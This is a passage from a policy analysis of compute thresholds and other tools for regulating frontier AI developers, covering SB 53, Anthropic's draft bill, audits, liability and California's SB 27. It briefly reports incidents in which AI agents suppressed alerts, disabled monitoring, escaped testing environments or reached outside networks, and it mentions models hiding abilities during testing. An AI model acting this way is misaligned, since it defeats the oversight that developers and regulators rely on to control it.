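| Dangerous-capability test | Which abilities matter and how to bring them out | Only partly | Weak testing or a model that hides its ability | High if everyone must test |
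| Risk estimate | How abilities lead to harm, and how often | Only as a rough forecast | The estimate may be wrong many times over | High if everyone must produce one |
| General capability index | Which benchmarks to include and how close to the best is too close | Only as a forecast | Misses specialised models; benchmarks wear out | Low if the tests are automated |
| AI research spending | What counts as AI research and how much frontier companies spend | Yes | Misses cheap followers; accounting disputes | Very low |
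| Revenue | Little | Yes | Misses rich laboratories with no sales | Very low |
| Training cost | The market price of compute | Yes | Rises as compute gets cheaper | Low |
| Number of users | How popularity relates to harm | No | Comes too late; hard to count for open models | Low until a model becomes popular |
| Type of use | Which uses are dangerous | Yes, for planned uses | Misses criminals and dangers during training | Depends on the use; often falls on customers too |

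## What follows from there being few frontier developers

According to premise 6, covering harmless models costs little because the rules apply to few developers. There are few frontier developers, which limits the total cost of regulation and gives officials few companies to question. But a law could also name such a small group directly instead of using a compute threshold. A handful of rich companies may also be able to influence the rules in their own favour.

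### Who they are and what they spend

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a proposal for federal law published in June, would cover only developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train. A developer would also have to either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI met both conditions in October, according to *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

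That is probably a slight undercount. Amazon and Microsoft easily meet the financial condition, so either would qualify with a single model above 10^25 FLOP, and the same may be true of the largest Chinese companies. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 12 developers worldwide with models above 10^25 FLOP, regardless of company size. The number is therefore between five and about a dozen, depending on the definition.

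All five companies on Huxiu's list are American, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area. Their closest followers are mostly Chinese, and many of them publish their models' weights. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models from any country lagged the frontier by about three months on average. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Duties that apply only to the five companies can therefore contain a dangerous ability only until another developer publishes a model that has it.

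At the rental price used earlier, $2 for 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, one of 10^26 FLOP about $139 million, and one of 10^27 FLOP about $1.4 billion. These figures leave out salaries, data and experiments. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's spending on compute in 2024 went on research rather than the final training of models it released. Developers who follow the leaders can spend much less than the leaders do. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put the rental cost of the final run for its V3 model, released in 2024, at $5.6 million.

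### The cost of covering five companies

If a light set of duties costs each company $10 million a year (an invented figure), covering five companies costs $50 million a year. Even if all five turned out to be harmless, the waste would be limited to that $50 million, less than a thousandth of the $65 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic alone was on course for in August, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026).

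There is little direct evidence of what compliance costs. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* inferred from OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements of Illinois's SB 315 that frontier companies did not expect the bill to be onerous. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the requirements would formalise practices it and many other frontier companies already followed. If so, the law adds little to those companies' costs, but it also does little for safety unless a company would otherwise have dropped one of those practices.

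Delaying a release can cost a company far more than paperwork does. A company with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in about $5.4 billion a month. If a new model would raise that revenue by a tenth, holding it back for a month costs the company about $540 million, which is 54 times the invented cost of a year's compliance. Customers also go without the model, and if it was harmless, these losses are all waste. Premise 6 is therefore plausible for duties to report and publish, but not for a power to stop releases, even if the law covers only five companies.

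### Questioning a handful of companies

A regulator of frontier AI can send a questionnaire to five companies, whereas Hayek's planner would have had to learn from millions of people who each knew a little. The regulator could learn from the companies' answers how much compute the largest training runs take, what the unreleased models can do and which safeguards are in use. Being able to collect this information is the best argument for premise 6 that doesn't depend on money, because it makes over-inclusion useful. A company whose models turn out to be harmless has still told the regulator something about where the frontier is.

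A questionnaire can collect only private knowledge, however, and each company has more reason to lie when there are few to ask. Suppose a regulator sets a requirement according to the average cost that companies report. A company that overstates its cost by $10 million raises the average by $2 million if there are five companies, but by only $10,000 if there are a thousand. In 1985 the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed setting each firm's terms by the other firms' figures, so that no firm can gain by exaggerating its own. This fails if the firms agree to exaggerate together, which is easier for five than for a thousand. At present the developers seem to be real rivals, judging by the public dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic over pretraining.

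### Naming the companies

If only five companies matter, a legislature could list them. A list would not become outdated as training methods improved, and it would cover Anthropic even if every Claude model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The US Constitution forbids legislatures from punishing named people or companies without a trial, but a law may name a company for other purposes. In 2018, for example, a federal appeals court upheld a statutory ban on government agencies using products from Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, because the ban was meant to protect government networks.

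New entrants are a serious problem for a statute that lists developers by name. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight months later, Inflection's founders and most of its staff left for Microsoft. xAI, which had announced itself less than two weeks before the commitments, was not among the seven, but Epoch AI estimates that it later trained the first model above 10^26 FLOP. A statute naming the same seven companies would have been out of date within a year, and xAI would have had no duties until the legislature passed another one.

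A list also treats similar companies differently. If it names the five largest developers, the sixth might be almost identical to the fifth but have no obligations. A threshold also separates similar companies just above and below it, but they can at least see why they fall on one side and predict what would move them to the other.

Officials could instead negotiate with each company. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes one recent such agreement, President Trump's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, as relying largely on companies to police themselves. Individual negotiation suits an industry whose developers have different problems, but it also lets officials reward friends and punish enemies. Huxiu reports that the government barred Anthropic's products from its agencies and labelled the company a national security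 risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for surveillance and lethal weapons. Anthropic eventually won in court, after heavy losses. In its framework, the company asks for a rule against favouring or penalising any developer on grounds unrelated to its models' evaluation record or dangerous capabilities.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, combines a threshold with a list. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it exceeds set figures for users and for turnover or market value. The European Commission then designates companies by name, and designated six in September 2023. A similar law for AI could let regulators list a company whose models were dangerous but took little compute to train. It would still need criteria for adding and removing companies, and those criteria would trigger regulation. A list can therefore correct a proxy's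 mistakes, but it doesn't remove the need for a proxy.

### Fixed costs and smaller rivals

Some compliance costs are about the same for any company. Writing a safety framework or hiring an outside evaluator costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one. With the invented figure of $10 million a year, one year's compliance compares with the cost of a single training run as follows:

| Training compute | Rental cost of the run | $10 million as a share of that cost |
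|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | 72% |
| 10^26 FLOP | $139 million | 7.2% |
| 10^27 FLOP | $1.4 billion | 0.7% |

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors proportionately more. If the law applied to every company that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, a company using 10^27 FLOP might welcome it for that reason alone.

Fixed penalties have a similar effect. The federal discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act has penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The maximum is less than 1 percent of Anthropic's daily revenue, but more than seven times that of a company at the draft's revenue floor of $50 million a year. Anthropic's framework would scale penalties with global revenue.

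A size condition protects small developers but creates a jump in costs at the cutoff. A company whose AI revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million would go from paying nothing to paying $10 million. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $50 million of revenue to cover that cost. Until then it has a reason to stay below the cutoff, like the French firms that stop growing just below fifty employees. A fast-growing AI company would pass through that range in a few months, so the incentive probably has little effect.

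### Anthropic's bill and Sacks's objection

David Sacks has long accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would hurt smaller competitors. In October 2025, when Sacks was the White House's AI adviser, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quoted him as saying that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder. In August 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company tried "very hard" to make proposals that put frontier companies at a disadvantage (*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, Fortune, 2026).

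On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A spokesperson told reporters that the draft represented the proposals in the June framework. The next day Sacks wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies, but that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduced the post and identified the 10^25 threshold as the point in dispute.

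Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Amodei had called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes, he argued that 10^25 FLOP was about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models, so the rules would cover developers of much less capable systems. He added that companies with more resources could absorb the costs more easily. Anthropic replied that the lower threshold would burden Anthropic itself the most, and Sam McCandlish disclosed in early December that most of the year's Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP.

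McCandlish's figures weaken Sacks's first point, because some models that advanced the frontier used less than ten times the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's reply is also plausible. If its competitors train at 10^27 FLOP, a threshold of 10^26 already covers their models, and lowering it to 10^25 would add duties mainly for Anthropic. But the reply doesn't address Sacks's second point, about which companies can absorb the cost. Anthropic could bear the largest share of the burden and still gain an advantage over smaller rivals, since it earns $10 million in about an hour and a half.

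### Which startups would be covered

The size condition is a better answer to Sacks. On its own, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover many startups, because they can afford a $14 million training run. Under the framework, however large its model, a startup has no obligations until it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If the bill follows the framework here, as the spokesperson's statement implies, it would exempt nearly all startups. Anthropic has also raised the revenue cutoff, which was around $100 million in its previous proposal, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*.

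Sacks had defended the use of open Chinese models in July. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that he cited the startups Thinking Machines, founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, and Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Both had built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Cursor would probably meet the size condition, since it announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in its first funding round in 2025. If it spent more than $1 billion of that on research in one year, it would meet the condition even with no revenue.

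Whether the law covered either company would then depend on how it counted compute. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on about 30 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula C = 6ND. If the base model's compute counts, a company that trained it further with another 4 × 10^24 FLOP would reach the threshold. If only the company's own training counts, as under SB 53's definition of a frontier developer, the company would have to use 10^25 FLOP itself. The framework's provisions on scope don't specify which method applies. A company with Cursor's revenue could easily afford even the full 10^25 FLOP.

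Sacks is therefore right that the bill could cover companies that people still call startups, but it would not crush them as he suggests. For a company with $1 billion in revenue, the hypothetical $10 million cost would be 1 percent of revenue.

Smaller startups would be exempt only while they stayed small. One with $50 million in AI revenue would reach $500 million in about two years if its revenue tripled annually, and in a little over three if it doubled. The framework adjusts its revenue figure for inflation but not for the growth of the industry. More of established software companies' revenue may also count as "AI-derived" as they add AI to their products. "Most of Silicon Valley" would still be an exaggeration, because most of these companies train no models with anywhere near 10^25 FLOP, unless adapting a large open model is enough to count. The framework recommends that a government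 agency review the criteria at least once a year, when it could settle that question and raise the figures.

### Critics who thought the bill too weak

Safety advocates made nearly the opposite complaint, and it was their criticism that put Anthropic "on the defensive", according to *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026). In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and reflected the company's business interests. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators. The draft would also override several state laws, enough that *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) judged it not clearly better than passing nothing.

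Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, has since said that the company would revise the draft bill's wording on state law to make clear that states kept a role in areas such as standards for evaluators. He conceded that the bar for blocking a model could not be so high that nobody ever used the power, and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds", according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He meant the thresholds for harm, such as $1 billion in damage, not the compute threshold. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said on December 7 that congressional offices had requested the text, that his team had gone beyond the intended task and that he had not read the text himself. He acknowledged mistakes in the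 process.

Sacks and the safety advocates both accused Anthropic of acting in its own interest, but the two accusations are hard to reconcile. A law that demands little of the companies it covers, and exempts small ones, can't do much to keep rivals out. The evidence fits the advocates' accusation better.

### Depending on companies for knowledge

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This can happen without corruption. If only five companies understand a technology, regulators will learn about it from the companies' staff, hire from them, and come to take for granted their view of what is practical.

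American aviation is a cautionary example, particularly because the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares Anthropic's proposed testing regime to that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA has long let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the company's aircraft, because they know the aircraft best. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a congressional committee found that this arrangement had created conflicts of interest, and that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own experts at Boeing's request.

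Anthropic's draft has some of the same weaknesses. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, developers could pay the evaluators who check their models, provided payment did not depend on the result. The evaluators could also certify themselves. The more careful June framework suggested licensing evaluators, rating them and assigning highly rated ones to developers at random, so that companies could not choose the most lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology also criticised frontier companies' detailed proposals for their own regulation. It found that one of these, from OpenAI, specified its provisions for overriding state law far more fully than its definitions of thresholds.

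California's record is consistent with industry influence but doesn't prove it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 1047, which failed, would have placed duties on compute providers and auditors as well as developers, while SB 53, which passed, covers only developers. The legislature may instead have decided to begin with duties it understood.

Officials would rely on the same people under a law that named the five companies or selected them by spending, so the compute threshold does not cause this dependence. A lower threshold could reduce it a little by covering developers outside the leading group, whose engineers could tell a regulator when a leading developer's claims were implausible.

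### When today's frontier becomes cheap

Few companies can afford to train the best models, and this may stay true. In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. But matching a given model's abilities gets cheaper over time. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year, the cost of a given ability falls 3.9-fold a year. An ability that costs $139 million to train today would cost about $36 million after one year, $9 million after two and $2.3 million after three.

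Premise 6 will then hold only if the threshold rises with the largest training runs, but a rising threshold weakens premise 4 because it exempts increasingly capable models. If the threshold instead falls to keep covering models with the same abilities, it may eventually apply to hundreds of developers, many of them small.

A larger number of developers would not by itself make the law's costs exceed its benefits, because the size of the group cancels out in the earlier test for covering a group of models. If 200 developers are each as dangerous as one of today's five, and the duties work as well on them, each is equally worth covering. But $10 million a year would be over four times the cost of a $2.3 million training run, so many small developers would give up, move abroad or ignore the law. The regulator would also have fewer staff to question each company. An agency with fifty inspectors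 has ten for each of five companies, but only one for every four of 200.

Open-weight models make this problem arrive sooner, because people who download one don't have to train anything and a regulator may never learn who they are. The framework would require a covered company to publish a risk report every six months, including on any substantially riskier models that it uses only internally. If such a model developed a dangerous ability just after one report, the public might not learn of it until the next. If Chinese models lag by the average that Epoch AI estimates, a downloadable model with the same ability could follow about a month after that second report.

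## What to require when no detailed standard exists

A regulator who cannot specify which safeguards make a frontier model safe can still require developers to disclose what they do, follow their own safety plans, pay for the harm they cause, or do less of the dangerous work. Some of these duties are far more burdensome than others, and the more burdensome the duty, the more it matters whether the threshold covers the right developers.

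In the earlier invented example, twelve models a year exceeded the compute threshold. Five of them were dangerous when the threshold was new, and two were dangerous after it had decayed. Each dangerous model carried $1 billion of expected harm. The table shows the share of that harm each duty would have to prevent to cover its cost. The cost of a month's delay is the earlier estimate for a company with Anthropic's revenue, and the other two costs are invented.

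| Duty | Cost per covered model | Share of harm it must prevent, new threshold | Share of harm it must prevent, decayed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the state | $1 million | 0.24% | 0.6% |
| Audited safety plan | $10 million | 2.4% | 6% |
| A month's delay | $540 million | 130% | 324% |

Reports are worth requiring even under a badly outdated threshold, provided they do a little good. A delay would cost more than it saved under either threshold, even if it prevented all of the expected harm. To justify delays, a supporter would need either a much better way of identifying dangerous models or reason to believe that the expected harm is far above $1 billion.

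The table leaves out dangerous models that fall below a threshold. A legislature can apply light duties to more developers, so one law can set a low threshold for reporting and a high one for any requirement that stops work.

### Disclosure under SB 53

California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects its models from theft. It must summarise its risk assessments in a transparency report on each new frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the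 Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

This design is called "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the report also emphasised protecting whistleblowers, who can tell a regulator what their employer would rather keep private. Senator Scott Wiener adopted the approach in July 2025, when he expanded SB 53 into a disclosure law for the largest companies, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

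*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's guide to putting SB 53 into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later policies. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

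Checking compliance is the weaker part of SB 53. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step but accept that California has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

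### What California learned in the first year

California learned from incidents in 2026 and then proposed stricter rules, as the design intends, but most of the knowledge that the public can trace did not come from required reports. OpenAI chose to announce the Hugging Face breach on July 21, and state officials said SB 53 had not required it to report the breach. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the company later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they reached outside networks. When the Governor of California recommended mandatory standards on November 18, he cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their testing environments. On December 7, less than five months after OpenAI's announcement, legislators introduced bills based on his recommendations.

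The reports required by SB 53 may have contributed more than outsiders can see. They are confidential, but the Government Operations Agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, when it wrote the November recommendations. The office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until January 2027. If the summary shows that companies reported incidents that were not publicly known, the case for the design will be much stronger. If it is nearly empty, the events of 2026 will look like an ordinary political response to a scandal.

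Punishing developers for what they disclose may also make it harder to learn from disclosures. In November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The state was entitled to use this, but other developers may now publish less. American aviation has a partial solution. Pilots can report their mistakes to a system that NASA runs, and the aviation authority generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A similar protection for frontier developers would have to exclude reckless conduct, or companies could avoid penalties for almost anything by reporting it.

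A reporting threshold that covers too many companies does less harm than one that covers too few, because a regulator who hears only from companies above the threshold will write the next standard around those companies' problems. This is a good reason to set a lower compute threshold for reporting than for any other duty in the law.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

Requiring a firm to write a safety plan and follow it is what the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer called management-based regulation in 2003. The firm must study its own operations, identify what could go wrong, and adopt procedures to prevent it. Other kinds of regulation tell a firm which equipment to use, or limit the harm it does and let it choose the means. American seafood and meat processors have been under management-based rules since the 1990s. They have to work out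 where contamination could enter their products, set limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, and keep records for inspectors.

Coglianese and Lazer thought this approach suits industries in which firms differ a great deal and regulators cannot easily measure the results. If firms were alike, the government could prescribe one method for all of them, and if it could easily measure the harm, it could set a limit and penalise firms that exceeded it. Neither option works well for frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about which stage of training creates more danger, so a single prescribed method would probably be wrong for one of them, and nobody can measure a model's contribution to a catastrophe that has not happened.

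Some evidence suggests that mandatory planning changes what firms do. In 2007 the economist Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 American factories and found that those in states requiring pollution-prevention plans had larger reductions in toxic releases, at least for the first few years. But factories could save money by wasting fewer chemicals, so they already had a reason to make the changes they found through planning. An AI developer may have no similar incentive to address a danger it finds to people outside the company.

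Penalising companies for breaking their own plans also encourages them to promise little. If one developer promises to test each new model for four weeks but stops after three, while another promises two weeks and completes them, only the first has broken the law, although it tested for longer. A fine of $1 million hardly matters to the largest companies, so the law mostly adds publicity and the possibility of an investigation. To prevent empty plans, the state has to set minimum contents, which requires some of the knowledge it was trying to do without.

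A moderately inaccurate threshold does little damage here, because a developer whose models are harmless can write a short plan explaining why. More effort is wasted if officials insist that every plan cover the same topics at the same length.

### Independent audits

The state can ask outsiders to check whether a developer follows its plan. The best evidence on how to organise this comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Factories had chosen and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The economists randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool, and had a second team repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely than those chosen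 by factories to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution.

The result supports random assignment and central payment for AI auditors, which Anthropic's June framework partly proposed and its leaked bill left out. But repeated measurements were essential in Gujarat, and only some of an AI auditor's work can be repeated that way. A second auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, stored its models securely and kept its agents' logs, but can't establish whether a model would behave well in circumstances that nobody has tested. Audits are therefore much better at detecting whether a developer kept its promises than whether those promises were adequate.

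AB 1 would go further than periodic audits. It would station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill and describes it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. American nuclear plants already have resident inspectors from the federal regulator. People who work on site can notice a skipped test or a disabled monitor that would not appear in a quarterly report. But they may also come to sympathize with the company, so the state would need to rotate the auditors.

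Qualified auditors are scarce, and an inaccurate threshold wastes their time as well as the developers' money. If 24 evaluators are split evenly among 12 companies, each company gets two, but if only four of the companies are worth watching closely, those four could have had six each. Developers and governments also recruit from the same small group. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined California's emergency services office, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. A law can reduce the waste by requiring a brief audit of every covered developer and using the results to decide which ones get an embedded team.

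### Mandatory standards and emergency shutdown

Under California Governor Newsom's November recommendations, the state rather than the companies would set baseline standards, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Newsom also told agencies to speed up the implementation of two recently signed laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

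In the recommendations, the baseline standards apply to "all AI companies". Taken literally, this would require independent testing of every startup that trains a small model, which is the expense a threshold is meant to avoid. AB 1 adds a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Continuous independent testing needs a threshold, but some baseline standards, such as a ban on false statements about safety tests, don't need one because they cost almost nothing.

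California also wants every covered company to have a verified procedure for shutting down its models, and it wants the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The procedure is fairly cheap to prepare, so a company that never needs it loses little. The order could be extremely expensive, but officials would issue it for a particular model after something had gone wrong, when they would have much better evidence of danger than the model's training compute. A crude threshold is therefore acceptable for deciding which companies must prepare a procedure, as long as officials don't use it to decide which models to shut down.

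The order is difficult to make effective. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a stolen copy or a model whose weights it has published. For open-weight models, the state would have to act before release, when it has much less evidence.

### Liability

Courts can also make a developer pay for the harm it causes, which requires no compute threshold. A company that trained a harmful model with 10^24 operations is as liable as one that used 10^27. In 1984 the legal economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation as ways to control risk. He found that liability works better when firms know much more than regulators about their own risks, because a firm that expects to pay for an accident will use what it knows to prevent one. Liability also costs less to administer, since courts act only when harm occurs. Regulation works better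 when firms could not pay for all the harm, or could expect to escape a lawsuit because the harm is hard to trace. Shavell concluded that governments would often do best to use both.

Frontier AI developers know more than officials, which favours liability. But liability cannot make a company act on knowledge that nobody has, and a company that could not pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent one, as shown under premise 1.

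The companies least able to pay damages are often those below a compute threshold, so liability cannot fill the gap left by an under-inclusive threshold, at least for catastrophes. Compulsory insurance would help. American law requires operators of nuclear plants to carry insurance and share the cost of a large accident, though it also caps their liability. An AI insurer would have the money to pay and a motive to check its customers' precautions, but it would struggle to set premiums for disasters with no record of past losses. The legislature would also still need a trigger to determine which companies must carry the insurance.

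*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators dropped liability provisions from SB 53, California's frontier AI law, after industry lobbying and before the bill reached the governor. *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White) reports that one of the bills introduced in December 2026 deals with developers' liability.

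Bonta's lawsuit shows what existing law can do in the meantime. He argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its conduct is a public nuisance, a long-established legal category for activities that endanger the community. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up the profits from them. The California Office of the Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) makes the externality argument that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves". Boone reported OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

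The suit avoids the limits in SB 53's definition of an incident, and nobody has to prove how much compute the model used. But if the state wins, the judge may have to decide which safeguards OpenAI must adopt, with no more scientific knowledge than the regulators had. A nuisance case also comes after the event. That suited the Hugging Face incident, where the damage was limited and the company responsible had identified itself. If an attacker used a model to help make a pathogen, it would be much harder to trace the harm back to the model.

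### Private regulators in competition

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark have proposed that private regulators supply the expertise governments lack. Under their scheme, first set out in 2019, the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve them. Every covered developer has to hire one of these regulators and obey its rules. The regulators compete for customers by finding cheaper or less intrusive ways to meet the government's goals. Officials supervise the regulators and can revoke their licences.

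Hadfield and Clark expect the profits to attract skilled people and investment in better methods, which public agencies on fixed salaries may not attract. A private regulator could also change its rules in a week. In Hayek's terms, the market would discover methods of regulation that no legislator could have written down. Hadfield was among the experts who advised on California's November report. SB 813's independent verification organisations resemble part of the scheme. The main difference is that Hadfield and Clark's regulators would write detailed rules as well as check compliance.

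The obvious danger is that developers will hire the most lenient regulator. The government is supposed to prevent this by measuring outcomes, which works for frequent accidents but poorly for catastrophes. Suppose the goal is at most one catastrophe for every 1,000 years that a developer operates, and a lax regulator permits ten times as many. If it oversees five developers for five years, the chance that nothing goes wrong is

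0.99^25 ≈ 78 percent

A good regulator would have a clean record about 98 percent of the time, so after five years officials would usually be unable to tell it from a bad one. They could measure less serious incidents instead, but they would need to know which of these predict serious ones.

Private regulators have more reason to avoid offending their customers when there are few frontier developers. A regulator with five customers loses a fifth of its revenue if one of them leaves. A lower threshold would give regulators more customers and make them less dependent on each one, but it would also force more harmless companies to pay for the service. The government could instead assign developers to regulators at random, as in Gujarat, but that would remove much of the competition that makes the scheme attractive.

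### SB 27 and the cap on research compute

A legislature can also cap compute itself. A developer may exceed a trigger if it accepts the duties that follow, but it may not exceed a cap. The arguments for a trigger depend only on compute identifying risky developers, so they do not justify a cap, which works only if reducing compute makes those developers less risky.

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7, 2026. The bill applies to a "very large frontier developer", which Lifland and colleagues describe as one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Focal News reported that Becker said these two triggers would cover the five companies moving fastest, though he did not name them.

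The cap limits what share of its compute such a company may use for frontier research, including training runs, experiments and AI agents that do research. The bill also imposes a waiting period after a developer last changes a model's weights. During this period, the company may serve the model to customers, keep training or evaluating it, and use it for safety and security, but may not use it to automate frontier research. Both limits would start on April 1, 2027, but the bill leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank. The Office of Emergency Services would review the limits every quarter and could add others from July 2027. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

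The main purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Other bills introduced the same day would go further. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

A cap suits a regulator who doesn't know which safeguards work. Economists distinguish how carefully a firm does something from how much of it the firm does, and officials can limit the amount without knowing what careful work looks like. A cap could also help developers who want to slow down but fear their competitors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke in support of the bill, said that companies "are not willing to risk falling behind", as White reported. If the same limit applies to all five developers, none falls behind the others by obeying it. Lifland and colleagues,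 who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, hope that it might gain as much as a year for safety research and for federal or international agreements, though they call that estimate quite optimistic.

They also see a serious flaw in exempting models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, because a company could do its research with these smaller models. Training methods improve so fast that a new model just below the threshold may be better than the older, larger one that the waiting period would allow. Developers would have a far stronger reason to use this exemption than to avoid a reporting duty. If the cap costs a company $500 million a year, escaping it is worth a hundred times the $5 million cost of compliance in the earlier example. Developers would then look for ways to do more with less compute, which would make the 10^25 threshold out of date even sooner.

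A cap on the *share* of compute used for research favours companies with many customers and doesn't limit the total amount of research. Suppose the cap is 50 percent. One company uses 60 units of compute for research and 60 to serve customers, so it complies. Another also uses 60 for research but only 20 for customers, so it has to cut its research to 40, half its total of 80. If the first company doubles the compute it uses for customers, it can double its research too. Mowshowitz notes that an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon supports other parts of the bill but worries about fractional caps.

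Lifland and colleagues point out that independent checks of the compute figures would start only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap, and that developers could choose the counting method that made their research share look smallest. Startups below the spending threshold could also do research with the large developers' models and pass on the results.

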